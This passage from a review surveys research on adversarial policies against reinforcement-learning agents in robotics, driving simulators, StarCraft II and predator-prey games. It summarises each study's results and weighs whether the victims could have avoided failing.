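The clearest case comes from a toy simulator in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person walks around on the other side of a road. Neither may cross the road, so the person can affect the robot only through what the robot observes. The robot observes 12 exact numbers, two of which give the person's position.

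The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and loses 0.005 points per timestep. Five robots learned the task through PPO alongside a person who moved at random. Three adversarial people then trained against each robot and were rewarded for lowering its score. Every robot and every adversary trained for 800,000 timesteps, whereas the adversaries in the humanoid attack needed little training compared with their victims.

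Every robot scored close to the maximum of 6 in all 30 test runs alongside the random walker. Adversaries lowered the average score by up to 126%. The drop can exceed 100% because a robot loses 2.5 points when an episode reaches its limit of 500 timesteps, so a robot that picks up one box and then stops ends on −1.5. In a typical failure, the person loiters near a corner of the map, and the robot freezes on its way to the second box. The paper describes "all three robots" as badly affected although five were trained, so the number of vulnerable robots is unclear.

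Some adversaries also worked against robots they had not been trained against. One adversary trained against the fourth robot cut the third robot's score by 6.05 points, and harmed the second robot's performance more than the adversaries trained against that robot did. The adversaries transferred much better here than in Sumo Humans, perhaps because all five robots had trained with the same kind of random walker and so had the same weakness.

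A competent robot finishes in about 90 timesteps. In that time, a person who picks a new random action at every step typically ends up about 8 steps from the start. A person who keeps each direction for 5 to 15 steps ends up about 30 steps away, if walls are ignored. Robots that trained with people moving in this second way averaged at least 5.27 points against every adversary. Their networks still gave weight to the person's position, so the robots had not learned to ignore it.

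Unfamiliarity therefore seems to explain more of the robots' failure than the runner's, since the runner coped easily with a twitching blocker. One could test this directly by placing a motionless person in the corner and seeing whether the original robots freeze. The improved robots also need to be tested against adversaries trained afresh to attack them, and the paper doesn't make clear whether this was done.

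### When is a crash the victim's fault?

*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) describes an earlier adversary that learned to drive into its target from behind at high speed. It also describes tests with simulated pedestrians in which the pedestrian was at fault in most of the collisions.

Because such crashes reveal little about the victim's driving, they restricted their own adversary, which drives the lead car on a straight highway while the victim tries to stay 2 seconds behind. The lead car can't brake harder than 6 m/s² or leave a set speed range, such as 12 to 30 m/s. At each timestep, the adversary's reward is 1 divided by the gap in seconds, capped at 100.

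A quick calculation supports the claim that a careful follower could avoid these crashes. At 30 m/s, a 2-second gap is 60 metres. Suppose the lead car brakes as hard as it is allowed to, down to 12 m/s, on the most slippery road in the tests, where the follower can brake at only about 3.9 m/s². The gap shrinks by about 14 metres if the follower reacts at once and by about 32 metres if it reacts a second late.

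The experiments used CarMaker, a detailed vehicle simulator, and two victims, one trained by imitating an expert driver and the other by reinforcement learning. Both had completed ten hours of hand-designed tests without a crash, and the imitation-trained victim had looked slightly safer in those tests. In 50,000 episodes each against adversaries, the imitation-trained victim crashed 11,227 times and the other crashed 16 times.

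The adversaries exploited a specific mistake by the imitator, which kept accelerating to close any gap longer than 2 seconds, even if the lead car was already braking. One adversary slowed down, sped up again, waited until the imitator was accelerating hard behind it, and then braked. The imitator had never trained by self-play, so this kind of weakness can arise without self-play.

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, then retrained the imitator against adversaries subject to the same limits. A penalty for departing from its original behaviour helped it keep its ordinary driving skill. The table shows how often each version crashed in 2,500 episodes against newly trained adversaries, averaged over five runs.

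| Retrained against | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 800 |
| 1 fixed adversary | 2,490 |
| 1 adversary that kept learning | 1,150 |
| 5 that kept learning | 456 |
| 10 that kept learning | 224 |
| 25 that kept learning | 78 |
| 50 that kept learning | 320 |

Retraining against one fixed adversary made the car perform far worse, even in ordinary traffic, where it crashed 55 times. Without the penalty, the same retraining produced a car that never crashed but stayed an average of 585 metres behind the lead car. The best version cut crashes by 90%. Results got worse with 50 adversaries, possibly because every version had the same total number of retraining episodes, so the car had half as many episodes against each adversary as it did with 25.

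### Putting a careful driver in the victim's place

Limiting the adversary's speed works on a straight road, but busy traffic requires a more general test. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replay the adversary's movements with a reference driver in the victim's place. This driver is a model of the "careful and competent driver" in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. A crash counts against the victim only if the reference driver avoids it.

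They applied this test to four methods of generating crashes in recorded city traffic, including their own, CARS, which trains an adversarial driver with PPO.

| Method | Crashes the reference driver avoids | Timesteps with implausible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

By this standard, counting every crash would overstate the victim's failures by a factor of 2 to 14 with the three older methods. CARS did almost as well against two driving policies it hadn't trained on (87.8% and 86.0%), which suggests that it finds situations that are hard for several policies more often than it finds quirks of one.

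The figure for CARS depends on which model of a good driver is used as the reference. It is 79.7% and 97.1% with two alternatives to the main model. The main model can brake but can't swerve from the victim's original path, and at roundabouts it avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. The replayed adversary also can't react to the new driver, so a reference driver that brakes early may avoid a car that would have adjusted in a live contest.

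Traffic that can't react also causes crashes by itself. *AETHER* (2026) tested four driving policies among cars that replayed recorded movements. Of 200 vehicle collisions that were not the tested car's fault, 98% were rear-end collisions, and the tested car had braked hard shortly before only 6% of them. When the other cars could respond, such collisions became much rarer, while at-fault collisions showed no clear change.

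Results from other recent attacks are harder to interpret. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) reports failure rates of 51.43% for two simple driving policies and 25.71% for a partly learned one. These rates would be consistent with 18 and 9 failures in only 35 scenarios. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures success by the drop in the other agents' reward. Neither measure shows how many failures a careful driver would have avoided.

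### Failing without an adversary

Self-play policies may drive badly even when nobody is attacking them. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested such policies in 1,000 busy traffic scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. The self-play policy averaged 59 out of 100 among cars like those it had trained with, 45 among rule-based cars and 37 among cars that replayed recorded human driving.

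Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to its training partners. But a rule-based planner, which had no training partners, also did better among the self-play cars (29) than among rule-based cars (24) or recorded ones (21), so some of the drop must come from harder traffic. If overfitting explains the rest, an attacker would have an easier task, because ordinary traffic already contains situations that the policy handles poorly.

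### Attackers who are neither ally nor rival

On a road, most of the cars nearby are neither helping the victim nor competing with it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes attacks by such bystanders in StarCraft II and in Highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The attackers learn the victims' fate only at the end of an episode, so they train a network to estimate a reward for each timestep from what they can observe. If $r_t$ is that estimate and $R$ is the final result, the network learns by reducing

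$$\Big(R - \sum_t r_t\Big)^2.$$

Its memory helps it identify which earlier events led to the result. The table shows the victims' win rates in percent.

| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II: one soldier against one | 100 | 4 |
| StarCraft II: one large unit against 30 small ones | 100 | 10 |
| StarCraft II: eight soldiers against eight | 95 | 8 |
| StarCraft II: mixed squads | 96 | 0 |
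| Highway: three victim cars, three neutral cars | 100 | 12 |
| Intersection: one victim car, three neutral cars | 72 | 28 |

The effects are large, but the results don't separate confusion from obstruction. Three cooperating cars can box in another car without exploiting any flaw in its policy. A masked victim or a reference driver would help distinguish the two. The table also has no comparison with neutral agents that move at random, although the paper criticises earlier work for lacking one. In the eight-a-side soldier battle, two attackers needed about 2 million episodes of training, which suggests that random movement would not have been enough there.

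On one StarCraft II map, retraining raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

### Attacking with a partial view

In a crowd, an attacker may not see every victim. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studied this in toy games where each agent is a disc on a plane. The victims are a team of slow predators, and the attacker controls faster prey that try to escape. The prey may miss some predators at random, see only those within a certain distance, or lose sight of any that enter a forest.

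SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each number of predators a prey might see, so a game with three predators requires four policies, for zero to three in view. Some of these situations are rare, which leaves their policies little data to learn from. For example, if a prey sees each of three predators with probability 0.75, it sees none only $0.25^3 \approx 1.6\%$ of the time. The method therefore copies experience between policies, more often when their situations are similar and when the receiving policy has little data. During play, each prey switches to the policy for the number of predators it currently sees.

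In games with two prey, three predators and a quarter of the sightings missing, the predators caught prey trained by self-play in 92% of episodes. The standard attack lowered this to 78%, and SUB-PLAY lowered it to 58%. Training the attacking prey took about 2.4% as long as training the predators.

The attack seems to exploit something about the trained predators, because the prey's tactics didn't help against predators that followed simple rules. Those predators caught these prey in 31% of episodes and randomly turning prey in 26%. The prey mostly fled to the edge of the map at full speed and dodged there, which looks more like good evasion than a way to confuse predators. Seeing the predators made almost no difference, as the trained predators caught the prey in 64% of episodes when the prey saw none of them and 63% when the prey saw them all.

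Ma and colleagues also tried defending with a pool of victim policies. The pool made almost no difference when the attacker had trained against every policy in it. When the attacker had trained against only a third of them, the effect ranged from weakening the attack by 43% to strengthening it by 10%.

### Stronger victims

Many of these victims are simple systems, but the defeats of KataGo show that neither skill nor planning guarantees protection. Planning ahead does make attacks harder, as Gleave predicted to Filan. However, a Go attacker can practise in a perfect copy of the game, and nobody has a perfect copy of a city street.

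### What happens on physical robots?

The closest thing to an adversarial policy on hardware is an attack from inside a team. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) report the first successful attack on real robot swarms. Their attacker controls a member of a cooperative group and uses its behaviour to push the others into bad decisions. This attack requires more access than an outsider normally has, and the earlier objection about lost teammates also applies.

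Two other experiments used no trained adversary, but the physical robots still struggled with behaviour they had not trained for. *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (2024) describes a small wheeled robot in a university building. The robot reached its goals without collisions whether pedestrians reacted to it or ignored it, but failed when they deliberately blocked its path. An adversarial policy has to do more than block a robot's path to matter in practice, because anyone can already do that.

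The other experiment, in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), used racing drones. One opponent transferred poorly from the simulator to the real track, and its odd flying often put the other drone in situations outside its training. The researchers conclude that it is hard to predict how a policy will perform against new opponents. Some of their drones crashed or failed on the real track, though none had in simulation.

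Attacks on robots more generally are still mostly simulated. A table in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists one attack on a real robot under "adversarial policy", but the survey also uses that label for methods that alter a victim's observations. *KlaskTron* (2026) introduces an open-source machine on which agents trained by self-play compete at a physical tabletop game. The machine would suit the experiment that is still missing, in which one agent's policy stays fixed while another agent trains to beat it.

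### From simulation to deployment

The table grades the main studies by realism and shows what each did to check that the victim could have avoided failing.

| Realism | Study | Trained adversary? | Could the victim have avoided failing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy simulator | *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Yes, the person could not touch the robot or the boxes |
| Toy simulator | Ma and colleagues | Yes | Unclear |
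| Simple driving simulator | *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Unclear |
| Recorded traffic, simple car physics | Xiao and colleagues | Yes | Usually, according to a reference driver |
| Detailed car simulator, one straight road | Kuutti and colleagues | Yes | Yes, because of limits on the lead car |
| Hardware | Li and colleagues | Yes, inside the team | Disputed |
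| Hardware | *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* | No | Unclear, people blocked the way |

An attacker outside the laboratory would need to train against a copy of the victim's policy in a simulator, since staging thousands of near-crashes with a real car would attract attention. Mass production makes the effort more worthwhile. Ma and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may leave a policy unchanged for months or years between updates, and an attack that works on one unit would then threaten every customer.

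The attack must also work with real sensors and physics. The imitator in CarMaker received just three numbers: its own speed, its speed relative to the lead car, and the gap between them. A real car has to estimate these from noisy sensors, so an attack that depends on exact positions or timing may stop working. The braking trick seems more robust because it only needs the lead car to slow down at a bad moment. The loitering person is harder to judge, because a real robot would freeze only if it first detected the person.
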